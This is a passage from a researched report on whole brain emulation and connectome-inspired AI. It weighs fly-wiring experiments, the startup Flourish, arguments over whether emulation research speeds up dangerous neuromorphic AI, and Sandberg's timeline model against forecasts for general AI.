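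Fly wiring helps with arithmetic, which no fly needs, but not with similarity search, which is close to what the smell circuit evolved to do. The advantage therefore probably comes from some general property of the network and not from particular circuits. Cho and colleagues found one candidate, which is that about 30% of connections in the fly have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5% after shuffling. If a shuffled network that kept its two-way connections did just as well as the fly's, engineers could copy that one statistic without reproducing the rest of the fly's wiring.

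For an engineer, the comparison with ordinary networks matters more than the comparison with shuffled wiring. On the sharpest turns, the fly-wired controller had an average error of 8.29°, compared with 13.90° for an ordinary network. But it had first learned to walk by imitating a different ordinary network, and it needed more memory and more time per step than ordinary controllers. Cho and colleagues compared their fly-wired language model with an ordinary network that had the same number of adjustable connections. The ordinary network scored only 8.7%, but it had just 5,058 units, about 3% as many as the fly network, so it was a poor example of what a good engineer would build. The fly network had about 7,000 adjustable numbers for every sum in its training set.

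Fly wiring may be more useful for making systems robust or efficient. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, a 2026 paper on robot navigation, describes a fly-based network that also takes in distance readings from a laser scanner. The paper reports that this network coped best when the robot lost its vision entirely, met unfamiliar textures or saw flickering light. A standard image network did better when only the left eye failed. The fly-based network needed 2.9 to 4.6 times fewer operations per step than the two image networks, but its estimated energy saving was modest. The system still needs repeated training runs and tests on real hardware.

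Cho and colleagues mention similar findings by McAllister and colleagues, who worked with small pieces of the fly connectome. These pieces performed about as well as random networks, but their performance fell less when they lost neurons. The worm's connectome has had less serious use in AI. In the digital sphinx, it controlled a fly's legs, but a trained network did the learning.

### Running copies

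No deployed AI system appears to contain a running copy of an animal's circuit, although companies don't publish everything that goes into their products. People run such copies for other purposes. Wang and colleagues, for example, put the fly brain on Intel's research chips at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States to find out whether such hardware could handle the irregular connections of a real brain.

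*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a model of 172,433 fly neurons that uses Shiu's published settings, without any fitting, to show which behaviours the wiring alone can explain. The game-playing flies are mostly entertainment, and in some of them the connectome is, as Mineault puts it, "beside the point".

A copied circuit is also awkward to use as a component. It is built to receive signals from a fly's eyes, antennae and legs and to drive a fly's muscles, so engineers have to convert both its inputs and its outputs. Training could fit it to a new job, but it would then share only the fly circuit's layout and would no longer be a copy.

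### Flourish

The largest investment in AI that borrows from brains is in Flourish, an American startup. It reportedly raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). Bezos, the founder of Amazon, reportedly provided about a fifth of the money. The other investors include Lux Capital, Google's investment arm GV, and Catalio, a healthcare fund that employs one of the researchers behind the fly-larva network.

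The company's founders are Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who helped create the web browser Internet Explorer. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April that Reardon was raising funds to develop energy-efficient AI. Wired described the project as a search for the brain's "core algorithm".

Flourish plans to run its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes. One of its main subjects will be cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex. So Flourish is looking for a principle in the mammalian brain, and its plan makes most sense if the cortex repeats one basic operation everywhere, as Mountcastle proposed. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) contrasts this approach with the rest of the industry, which is building bigger models on more chips.

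According to Flourish, a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, which runs on roughly 20 watts, so the card would use about 600. The company hopes to cut this more than tenfold, to less than 60 watts. Value The Markets' *Flourish Lands $500 Million to Revolutionize AI with Neuroscience Research* gives a consistent range of 20 to 50 watts, about the power of a laptop, for the planned system, Cortex AI. The comparison with a brain is slightly misleading, because a card in a data centre can serve many people at once, so each answer takes less energy than the card's power rating suggests.

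Flourish had no product to sell when it raised the money, and it does not seem to have demonstrated a working system since. Deutscher reports that the company expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to offer a model for consumer devices that keeps learning as people use it, and it is in talks with a chipmaker about a processor to run the model. Some critics of brain emulation would consider the company's success dangerous because it could speed up AI in general.

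### Compared with the rest of AI

Most of AI's progress since 2017 has come from methods that draw little on connectomes. Large language models use transformers, a network design that engineers developed for processing language, and enormous amounts of text and computing power. The basic idea of a network of simple units with adjustable connections did come from brains, but it is decades older than any insect connectome. Liang and colleagues describe deep learning as taking high-level inspiration from biology without being biologically realistic.

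Connectome-based networks have so far mostly worked on problems that other AI systems solved long ago, such as reading digits and adding small numbers. This is partly because few people have tried anything bigger. A complete wiring map of an adult fly's brain has been available only since 2024, and the teams are small. Senge worked alone, and Cho had two colleagues. Larger networks and more training might produce more impressive results.

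But more money would not have changed Senge's main finding that random connections work as well as a fly's for similarity search. Ryali and colleagues got better results by letting the network learn its connections, with a rule that uses only information local to each synapse. This is further evidence that a brain's learning rules are more useful to AI than its wiring. Flourish's plan for a model that keeps learning depends on finding such rules, and the company would need to show that its model learns better than an ordinary one with the same data and power.

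## Whether work towards emulation would produce dangerous AI before it produced a human emulation

Flourish is deliberately looking for the brain's learning methods. A laboratory that only wanted to copy brains might find them too, long before it could copy a person. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom listed neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles or parts from brains without copying any particular one, among the useful products of partial results in emulation research. Some people who worry about AI now see this by-product as a reason not to do the research.

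### From selling point to warning

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) expected that work towards human emulation would first "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI". The technology would then allow crude emulations with distorted, roughly human minds, and only later a faithful human emulation.

Bostrom considered that outcome undesirable because developers could succeed without understanding what they had built. He compared designing AI from mathematical principles to working out the answers in an exam, and borrowing from the brain to copying a classmate's paper. If a machine will surpass human intelligence, its developers should ideally be able to prove theorems about how it will behave as it improves, which they probably couldn't do if they had copied its key parts from a brain.

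In the book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI as the least safe of three routes to general intelligence. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares the three:

| Route | What developers do | What could make the result safe |
|---|---|---|
| AI designed from scratch | Devise their own algorithms | A design clean enough to align with chosen values |
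| Neuromorphic AI | Copy some features of the brain into a new design | Very little, since it is messy and has no built-in human values |
| Whole brain emulation | Scan one person's brain and run the copy | The compassion and other values of that person |

Eth draws the relationship between a design's safety and its likeness to a human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety first falls as the likeness increases, because the design gets harder to analyse. It rises again only when the likeness is very close, since the machine then has a person's values as well as abilities.

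Bostrom argued that AI designed from scratch will eventually be the most powerful kind, so humanity will have to survive its arrival even if emulation comes first, and would then face two dangerous transitions. Eth replied that emulation would make the transition to designed AI safer, because carefully chosen people, running as fast emulations, could work on aligning it. But Eth considered speeding up emulation worthwhile only if it doesn't make neuromorphic AI more likely to arrive first.

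Eth proposed meeting the condition by developing nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that would record what happens inside and between cells in a living brain. Eth thought an emulation would need such detail, whereas neuromorphic AI could be built from general principles. The probes might also help neuromorphic AI overtake AI designed from scratch, but Eth expected this to matter less because those two were unlikely to arrive close together.

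Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose neuromorphic AI has an 80% chance of arriving before emulation and a 50% chance of arriving before AI designed from scratch. If these outcomes are independent, it has a 40% chance of arriving before both. Now suppose the probes speed up emulation by two years relative to neuromorphic AI, and neuromorphic AI by two years relative to AI designed from scratch. If emulation and neuromorphic AI would otherwise arrive close together, two years might cut the 80% to 60%. Neuromorphic AI and AI designed from scratch could arrive decades apart, so two years might raise the 50% only to 55%. The chance that neuromorphic AI comes first would then fall to 33%.

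The weak point is the assumption that the probes would help emulation more than they would help neuromorphic AI. A device that recorded synapses changing in a living animal would reveal the brain's learning rules, which are probably what a designer of neuromorphic AI would most like to know. The 2025 plan for emulation also does not use such probes.

#### What the workshops concluded

Opinion among people concerned about AI has shifted back and forth. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) reported that the vast majority in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer way to enter the age of general AI.

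Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, took a less favourable view. Their best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. They put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if AI built without emulation came first, which might be a strong reason to speed up emulation, but they also thought neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before emulation. The deciding reason was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, and they preferred it later.

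The often repeated figure of an 85% chance that neuromorphic AI would come before emulation also reportedly came from the workshop. If so, it deserves little weight, because it was the judgement of a small group that already took the danger seriously. According to the workshop's own report, there were also many shortcomings in how the estimates were collected, and in 2011 nobody had a fly connectome or a modern language model to reason from.

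By 2023, shorter forecasts for general AI had revived interest in speeding up emulation. According to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Neurotech Workshop 2023* (2023), some people hoped that well-aligned emulations could arrive in time to reduce the danger from other AI. The organisers listed three conditions: general AI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation a lot, and the speed-up must not create other risks. The spillover argument challenges the third condition.

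### The 2026 version

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* sets out the argument in most detail. Its author would welcome a finished human emulation, despite the risks of giving one person so much power, because that person could think quickly, improve their own mind and perhaps prevent a disaster with AI. The author objects to partial progress. They estimate that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, and that a programme that makes progress is far more likely to stop in that range.

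#### Partial copies come first

The author expects progress to be gradual because the parts of the problem differ so much in difficulty. Deep brain regions are harder to reach than others. Some processes take milliseconds, while others, such as changes in which genes a cell uses, take hours or days. An emulation could arrive in one step only if researchers learned nothing useful about brains for most of the project and then received all the data at the end.

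The animal work supports this, since wiring maps, recordings and knowledge of learning rules have advanced at very different speeds.

The author says researchers will make "partial brain emulations" on the way to a human emulation. The term covers anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron, and the author also uses it for the methods and knowledge needed to build such things. Under a definition this broad, partial emulations would almost certainly come first, so the author needs to defend the claim that AI developers could turn one into something dangerous.

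#### AI developers make use of them

The author argues backwards from success, without trying to predict which partial result would be dangerous. Supporters want a human emulation because it could do something that existing AI can't, such as rapidly making itself more intelligent. A successful project must therefore have given a computer an ability that AI companies' systems lacked. Well before finishing, the project would probably have had methods that an AI company could combine with its own training techniques to get much the same ability.

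AI companies are also better equipped than neuroscientists to turn such ingredients into working systems. The author cites Flourish and Astera Neuro, a second group with similar plans and funding, as evidence that people would use the results immediately.

This part of the argument has a gap. Supporters may want an emulation because they could trust it, not because it is more able than other AI. An emulated scientist who was no cleverer than existing systems could still usefully check their work. A project with that aim could succeed without producing any ability that AI companies lacked.

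There is also some tension within the essay. The author argues that a powerful mind needs a great many brain mechanisms, and that deleting one kind of cell or circuit would often leave it badly damaged. If so, a copy with half the mechanisms should be more like a brain-damaged patient than a dangerous genius, unless something else can replace the missing half.

#### Machine learning fills the gaps

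The author argues that machine learning can lead work towards emulation to produce dangerous AI before it produces a human emulation. In any project, researchers will find some mechanisms too hard to measure and will be tempted to train the model until it works. In the author's view, each round of such training adds more to the model's ability than to its likeness to a human, because many possible mechanisms would make a model useful but only a few would make it think as people do. It is also much easier to score a model on whether it completes a task than on whether it does so in a human way.

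A system that combined copied parts of the brain with trained components for the rest might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then drift, as learning rules unlike any human's gradually changed it. It would also show AI developers how to build more such systems and improve them.

The fly visual model is good evidence for the claim about likeness, because its score on motion detection barely distinguished the right mechanism from the wrong one. A model of a human mind judged by a similarly weak test could be competent at its work but care about the wrong things.

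Evidence that the hybrid would be unusually powerful is much weaker. In most connectome projects so far, the copied part contributed little compared with the trained part. A partial emulation helps an AI developer only if it does something that ordinary training can't do as cheaply.

#### The values come last

The argument that a human emulation can be trusted because it would have human values applies only to a close copy. The author thinks that many separate features of the brain support decent behaviour, and that losing any of several could make an emulation unsafe to run. Researchers seem unlikely to get the mechanisms for intelligence and those for decency right at the same time.

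One reader of the essay thought it understated the danger of finished emulations. People are not perfectly aligned with one another and, judging by history, those with far more power rarely treat the rest well. If some emulations improved themselves until they were far more powerful than everyone else, even successfully emulating humans might be dangerous.

### Does the argument apply to worms, flies and mice?

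The essay is mainly about human brains, but on the staged route researchers would spend years on animals first. Progress on this route is as likely to be gradual as on any other, because each animal is a step towards the human brain. Whether the other parts of the argument hold depends on the species.

A worm emulation would offer AI developers very little. The essay defines a partial emulation by its share of what makes human brains powerful, and a worm has nothing like a cortex. AI has so far gained only modestly from research on flies, and those gains didn't require a connectome. A faithful fly emulation would have to include the rules by which dopamine changes a fly's synapses. Those rules could help engineers make cheap chips that learn as they run, which would be useful but far from general intelligence.

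The mouse is different because it has a cortex. If the cortex uses much the same learning procedure in all mammals, a mouse emulation that learned as mice do would contain a working version of the procedure behind human thought. As the author points out, a team that can copy a whole brain could already copy a small piece of cortex, so the sensitive result might come before a whole mouse emulation, from an emulation of a few cubic millimetres of cortex that learns correctly.

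Another reader objected that any sensible project would start with flies and mice, and would learn which biological details matter long before running anything that could modify itself. This is a fair response to the fear of a laboratory accident, but it doesn't address the author's concern that outsiders might enlarge or retrain an emulated mouse cortex.

Emulating animals first also changes the balance of benefit and harm. Eth's curve rises at the end because a close copy of a person has a person's values. Completing a mouse emulation would not bring the same safety benefit, because even a perfect copy would have only a mouse's values. Until the human stage, the work benefits AI safety only through the knowledge it produces, and whether that knowledge is worth the risk depends on what kind it is.

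### Ways round the problem

#### Copying without understanding

A project could try to avoid learning anything useful to AI developers by scanning a brain in extreme detail and simulating it from the scan, without studying how the brain works. According to the essay, this is logically possible. A team with a scanner that recorded every atom could run an atom-by-atom simulation and, if it failed, disband without publishing.

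In practice, the author says, researchers would have to take shortcuts. They would test draft models on small pieces of tissue and look for simplifications, and each step would produce a partial emulation. A common suggestion is to model one neuron or one small column of cortex very accurately and reuse that model throughout the brain. But a compact model that works everywhere in the cortex is also what an AI developer would want.

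Steven Byrnes, whose division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems came up earlier, agrees that the method won't work. In a comment on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes notes that even the fastest modern computer can't simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time. People who run *Pong* today reproduce its logic instead. Byrnes expects the same of brains and concludes that emulating one requires understanding it first.

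The fly feeding model is a partial counterexample. It predicted behaviour from wiring and one fitted number, but it can't learn, which is the ability at issue.

#### Leaving out learning

Another approach is to copy only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out the slow chemistry of learning. If the dangerous algorithms are in the slow processes, an emulation without those processes would not reveal them.

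The author replies that an electrical copy wouldn't be much use either. It might be accurate for a second or for 30 seconds, but not for ten minutes, because by then a person has begun to form new memories and ideas. The author guesses that a copy that stayed accurate for one minute would be about as useful as a modern language model, which the world already has. But elsewhere in the essay, the author concedes that an electrical copy might be both useful and fairly easy to make.

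One reader suggested getting more from short-lived copies by starting many from the same snapshot, having them pass parts of a problem to one another, and stopping each before it drifts too far. The author was quite sceptical that copies lasting 2 or even 30 minutes could solve an important problem this way, but found 5 or 10 hours more plausible and thought a month was probably enough. The reader thought copies lasting six months had a better than 20% chance of being able to "save the world" within five years.

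Both people are guessing, but they put the useful range well beyond the point at which a brain that can't learn breaks down. An emulation that stays accurate for a month must be able to remember the previous week, so leaving out learning makes the project safer mainly by making it less valuable.

#### A sealed project

The author thinks it implausible that a government or company could keep everything secret until the human emulation was finished, because the project would take many years and build the most complex thing people have ever made. Staff leave and take their knowledge with them, and outsiders who learn only that something is possible may work out how to do it.

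*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and a peak workforce of 1,500 to 4,000 people. Fewer than 500 people worldwide now work specifically on brain emulation, so a secret project would have to hire most of the field and train several times as many newcomers.

The author does allow that a secret race to emulate a person might be worth trying if Flourish or a similar company had already discovered the brain's main algorithms but had not yet built a dangerous AI with them. Emulation research could then reveal little more, and the race would be shorter because the company had already solved the hardest part.

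#### Mapping the wiring only

Byrnes, who has the most developed proposal for safer research, argued in 2023 that mapping brains would on balance reduce the risk from AI, because wiring maps would reveal more about the brain's steering subsystem than about its learning subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, seems to repeat one procedure over a large area. Laboratories have studied small pieces of it for decades, and a larger map would mostly record what one animal had learned. The steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains thousands of circuits with separate jobs, and a map would greatly help researchers find them.

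Those circuits matter for AI safety because they probably produce human drives, including compassion. If developers build AI that learns the way the cortex does, they will have to choose what it finds rewarding. Byrnes would like them to know beforehand how evolution solved that problem.

According to Byrnes, specialists characterise about ten of these groups of neurons a year, out of a few thousand. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could show which groups to study in detail first, but it wouldn't replace those studies.

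Marblestone and Payne make a similar case to policymakers in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They complain that existing maps of mammal brains leave out the deep structures most involved in reward, self-control and social behaviour. In their view, today's methods of training AI on people's ratings shape what a system does but do not seem to change its internal drives.

The essay gives this argument only slight support. Mapping that brings a human emulation much closer must also bring the dangerous partial results closer, and mapping that doesn't lacks the main benefit supporters promise. A published connectome would probably make those results easier for others to build, and a complete one would include the cortex along with the deep circuits. The essay also treats the general pattern of reasoning as suspect, because others have accepted a little extra AI progress in exchange for a lot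 of safety research, and it has turned out badly. It compares funding such work to shopping at a dishonest used-car lot, where one of the cars may be a bargain but a buyer who can't tell which should go elsewhere.

Byrnes thinks this is an overreaction and that each proposal should be judged on its details. A typical mistake, in Byrnes's view, is to publish something because safe AI will need it, without noticing that all general AI will need it and so somebody would have discovered it anyway. Research on rewards is different because developers can build a powerful learning system without knowing how human compassion works, so they have little reason to find out.

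Part of the disagreement is about timing. The author thinks general AI is probably over 20 years away, though the author expects almost nobody to agree, and hopes that treaties and social pressure can delay it further. On that view, anything that shortens the delay is harmful. Byrnes thinks general AI will probably arrive within 20 years, doubts that anyone can stop basic research worldwide, and would accept AI arriving slightly sooner in exchange for a better chance of making it safe.

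Byrnes makes the stronger argument about wiring maps. Evidence from flies suggests that a connectome doesn't contain the brain's learning rules, and the complete maps published so far have done little for AI. But this argument defends only the mapping, and the 2025 plan for emulation goes much further. It would pair maps with recordings and use them to learn how structure determines function. Byrnes agrees with the essay that a project aimed at a true human emulation would probably do harm.

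The order of the work also matters. Microscopes can't see much deeper than the cortex in living mammals, so a programme that relied on imaging them would learn mostly about the cortex, the part Byrnes wants to leave until last. A cautious funder could instead pay to map dead tissue, starting with the hypothalamus and brainstem of a mouse. These are also much smaller than the cortex and would be cheaper to map.

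### How much would it speed up AI?

None of this shows how large the danger is. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring forward general AI by about a day. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the calculation, which the memo describes as rough. The memo's author also opposes the spending, but because they believe emulations would arrive too late and cost too much to help.

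The estimate multiplies the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience by the share of relevant neuroscience that $100 million would fund. The world spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on research into how brains compute. If general AI is further away, neuroscience has more time to contribute, but the $100 million is a smaller part of the total spending over that time. These two effects cancel, so the estimate does not depend on when general AI arrives.

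| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of one year's relevant research | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Product, as a fraction of a year | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| AI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The top row matters most because it varies tenfold, while the second row varies only twofold. The memo bases the top row partly on the history of machine learning. In a list of 20 major advances, 2 drew heavily on neuroscience, both from 1989 or earlier: the idea of a neural network, and convolutional networks, which process images. Another 5 had a weak connection to neuroscience, and 13 had none, including the transformer.

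Even some of the weak cases are doubtful. Temporal-difference learning, a method for learning from delayed rewards, dates from 1988. Neuroscientists did not find that dopamine cells behave similarly until 1997, so the idea reached biologists from computer science. The memo cites Gershman's argument that most of the famous examples also passed from computer science to biology.

Spending suggests a similar figure. Companies and governments spend $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research, compared with $2 billion to $4 billion on relevant neuroscience, more broadly defined. If studying brains contributed much more than 2% of AI progress, AI companies would be making an enormous mistake by not hiring more neuroscientists. The memo's average across the possibilities is 3%, although its most likely value is zero.

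#### Why the past may be a poor guide

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI. It argues that there has been little to take because neuroscience is hard and has not got far. A project close to emulating a human would, by definition, have got much further than any before it.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test, because any lack of results so far can be attributed to the research being at an early stage. It does imply that AI should begin to benefit as brain data improve. The data have improved greatly since 2024, at least for flies, and AI has gained very little from them. This is only mild evidence against the essay, since a fly has no cortex.

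The two estimates also concern different things. The memo treats $100 million for emulation as an average slice of neuroscience, whereas the essay is about research chosen because it captures how brains think. Small changes to the memo's central case show how much depends on this:

| Change to the central estimate | AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 days |
| Neuroscience supplies 10% of AI progress | 2.6 days |
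| Emulation research is 10 times as useful to AI as other neuroscience | 7.7 days |
| The project costs $1 billion, as a mouse emulation might | 7.7 days |
| Both of the last two | 77 days |

An average may be the wrong measure if the danger is a single breakthrough. The memo supposes a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight worth five years of AI progress, an assumption it calls generous. This would raise neuroscience's share of AI progress to 10%. The central estimate, an expected gain of 0.0021 years, is equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 2,400 of a five-year jump. If spending $100 million had a 1 in 100 chance of uncovering such an insight, the expected gain would be 18 days.

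For flies, 1 in 2,400 looks more reasonable than 1 in 100, though 1 in 100 would be easier to defend for a project that got a mouse's cortex to learn correctly in a computer. It also matters how far a discovery about brains would bring general AI forward, which can't be five years if other methods are going to produce it within three. One of the essay's readers made the related point that AI companies are already having no trouble improving their systems. Rapid progress in ordinary AI therefore makes the spillover from emulation less important and leaves less time for emulation to do any good.

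#### Small compared with what?

The memo calls an acceleration of about a day negligible, but its estimate of the benefits is also tiny. It estimates a 1% chance that emulations would help and that governments will have paused other AI development long enough to build them. In that case, it estimates a 0.3% chance that $100 million would make emulations arrive in time rather than too late, which would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying the three figures gives a reduction in risk of about 3 in a million.

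Whether losing a day outweighs the benefit depends on how much extra preparation time would reduce the risk. The loss (more exactly, 0.0021 years) cancels the benefit if a full year of preparation would reduce the risk by just 0.14 percentage points. If a year would reduce it by a full percentage point, the harm is about 21 in a million, or seven times the benefit. On the memo's own figures, the spillover could therefore decide whether the investment does more good than harm, even though it would hardly change when general AI arrives.

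## Whether the animal stages would give warning, and how their timing compares with that of AI

If researchers have to emulate a fly and then a mouse before they can emulate a person, the rest of the world should probably have years of warning before a human emulation. How many years depends on which of three things arrives last: computers that can run a human brain, machines that can scan one, or the neuroscience needed to turn the scan into a working model.

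### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when all three would be ready. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each unknown, works out what follows, and repeats this many times to find out how often each outcome occurs. Sandberg ran it 100,000 times with these inputs:

- The detail an emulation needs. Most draws fall near a detailed model of each neuron's electrical behaviour, but some need less and others need chemistry as well. The level of detail sets the computing power required.
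- The budget for computers, from $1 million to $1 billion.
- The future price of computing. The program fits curves to past data, and the curves rise steeply before levelling off.
- The year when serious work on scanning whole human brains begins, at some point in the 30 years after 2014.
- The time scanning then takes, about 10 years with a standard deviation of 10.
- The time neuroscience then takes, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

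An emulation becomes possible when the slowest of the three technologies is ready:

T = max(T_computing, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

In one run, for example, scanning might be ready in 2037, computers in 2048 and neuroscience in 2056. The emulation would then arrive in 2056, and Sandberg would count the run as limited by neuroscience.

Among the runs in which an emulation arrived at all, the median date was 2064. Half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Computers arrived last in 56% of these runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg also tried an older set of data on computing, and a version in which computing power grows exponentially without ever levelling off:

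| Assumption about computing | Runs with no emulation | Median date | Computers last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 20% | 2064 | 56% | 8% | 35% |
| Older data, levelling off | 51% | 2059 | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | none | 2115 | most | few | few |

The results are sensitive to how much computing power a dollar will buy in the future, and the model's 90% range for 2100 spans 37 powers of ten. The model also ignores the cost of electricity, although in some runs the first emulation would use more electricity than the world now generates. Sandberg warns that the inputs are largely guesses, so the dates deserve less weight than the reasoning about which technology comes last.

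### From a mouse to a human

The model doesn't include animals, but the order in which the technologies arrive determines how much warning animal emulations would give. If computers come last, scanning and neuroscience already work, so researchers can emulate a small brain as soon as they can afford the computing. They then have to wait for cheaper computers before emulating each larger brain. A human brain has about 1,230 times as many neurons as a mouse's, or just over ten doublings. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the mouse emulation would come about 18 years after the fly, and the human emulation about 20 years after the mouse.

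A better-funded project could shorten that gap. Schons expects a human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars and a mouse emulation about one billion. If the human project spent 30 times as much on computers, it would wait for only 5.4 doublings, or about 11 years.

If neuroscience comes last, computers and scanners good enough for a human brain might be available for decades before any emulation works. Sandberg points out that people might by then have stopped watching the field because it seemed to be getting nowhere. Once somebody found the missing rules, they could apply them to a mouse and a human almost at the same time. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book, contrasts this with the small steps in which technology usually improves. The commenter compares emulation to stealing a finished machine from a locked room, where better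 lock-picking tools bring no benefit until the door opens.

The table gives a simple timeline for each case, assuming that computing power doubles every two years and that the human project spends the same on computers as the mouse project. The scanning times are based on an estimate in the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* that 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year, and on the assumption that building them takes five years.

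| Last to arrive | Before the mouse emulation | After the mouse emulation | Warning from the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Fly emulations have worked for 18 years | Researchers wait for ten doublings | about 20 years |
| Scanning | Fly emulations work, but scanning a mammal costs too much | Factories build the microscopes, then technicians scan a brain | about 6 years |
| Neuroscience | No emulation works, although the equipment is ready | Technicians scan a brain, or use a scan they already have | a year or less |

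Researchers could learn how a fly's synapses change long before they learn how synapses change in a mammal's cortex. Fly emulations would then work for years before mouse emulations did. But a working fly emulation would be a poor guide to when human emulation would arrive, because nobody could tell how much longer it would take to learn the rules for mammals.

A late breakthrough would also have larger effects. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and neuroscience is ready 20 years after a given budget could first run one human emulation, the same budget would by then run about 1,000. In the most extreme runs of Sandberg's model, $1 million would pay for billions of emulations from the start, though he is unsure how seriously to take those runs.

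Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded for this reason that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, while computers were still slow enough that its effects could be gradual. They also suggested, more tentatively, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them might be safer, because there would then be more emulations at the start. That advice predates modern AI, and it is in tension with the worry that *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises about partial progress.

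### What is holding emulation back now

In 2014 the case with the longest warning was also the most common, but evidence since then suggests a case with less warning. Zanichelli and colleagues describe today's models as "severely data-constrained". In Sandberg's scheme this lack of data is mostly a neuroscience problem, because it concerns how to turn a scan into a model that runs.

The worm is the clearest case of emulation lagging behind hardware. According to Schons, one computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, enough for six worms, but around 40 years later no one has faithfully emulated the worm.

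In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Their 14,000 graphics processors took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their team, which was about a million times too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses. So computer simulations have nearly reached human scale before anyone has made a faithful copy of the smallest brain on the list.

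The computing needed for a more detailed human model also looks affordable. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 H100 chips for a model with five compartments per neuron, close to the level of detail Sandberg considered most likely. At $2 per chip per hour, running it for a year would cost about $350 million, which is within Sandberg's range of budgets. The memo cites a forecast that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for about 2,000 human emulations if used for nothing else.

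If computers will no longer arrive last, dropping the runs limited by computing and rescaling the rest gives a rough update of the 2014 shares. Neuroscience then comes last in about 80% of the remaining runs and scanning in about 20%, or 75% and 25% with the older data. A proper rerun would give somewhat different numbers, because the dropped runs might not divide in the same proportions. Computing could become the bottleneck again if an emulation turned out to need the state of individual proteins, or if memory and the links between chips failed to keep up.

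The alarm that Sandberg described therefore looks much less dependable than it did in 2014. But scanning a human brain is also a long way off, and the preparations would be hard to hide. The memo estimates that today's fastest electron microscopes would need about 190,000 machine-years to scan one human brain. Its estimate that 16,000 machines could do it in a year assumes a faster kind of light microscope that does not yet work at the necessary resolution. The world produces a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so an order for thousands might be a better warning of a human emulation than a working emulation of a fly brain.

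### Emulation and AI on the same calendar

The forecasts for emulation and AI barely overlap:

| System | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fly or zebrafish larva emulation | 2029 to 2034 | Schons |
| Mouse emulation | 2030s, or up to ten years later | Schons |
| Human emulation | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Schons |
| Human emulation | 2053 to 2080 (middle half of runs) | Sandberg |
| General AI | probably 2031 to 2036, and by 2046 | *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* |

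Schons calls the emulation dates optimistic, and they depend on funding that the field doesn't yet have. The memo's author suspects that Schons's human emulation would have fixed connections. If so, an emulation that can learn would come even later. The AI forecast is one person's judgement, but the recent record makes it hard to dismiss as too early.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported on that record in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR found that it is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable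 answers. Ten more doublings at that rate would bring the horizon to about 27,600 hours, or 14 years of full-time work, by late 2029, near the earliest date Schons gives for a faithful fly emulation. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and software is only part of what people do. Even so, general-purpose AI already does work that no animal can, while emulations cannot yet learn as a fly does.

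People may also skip the animal stages and model human brains directly. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project that will train a model of the human brain on data collected over the next five years, and reports remaining questions about whether it is feasible or useful. A model that learns to reproduce such data would be a simulation by the 2008 definitions, unless it also copied the brain's inner workings. Such a simulation could therefore appear before any mouse emulation without implying that a human emulation was close.

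### If general AI comes first

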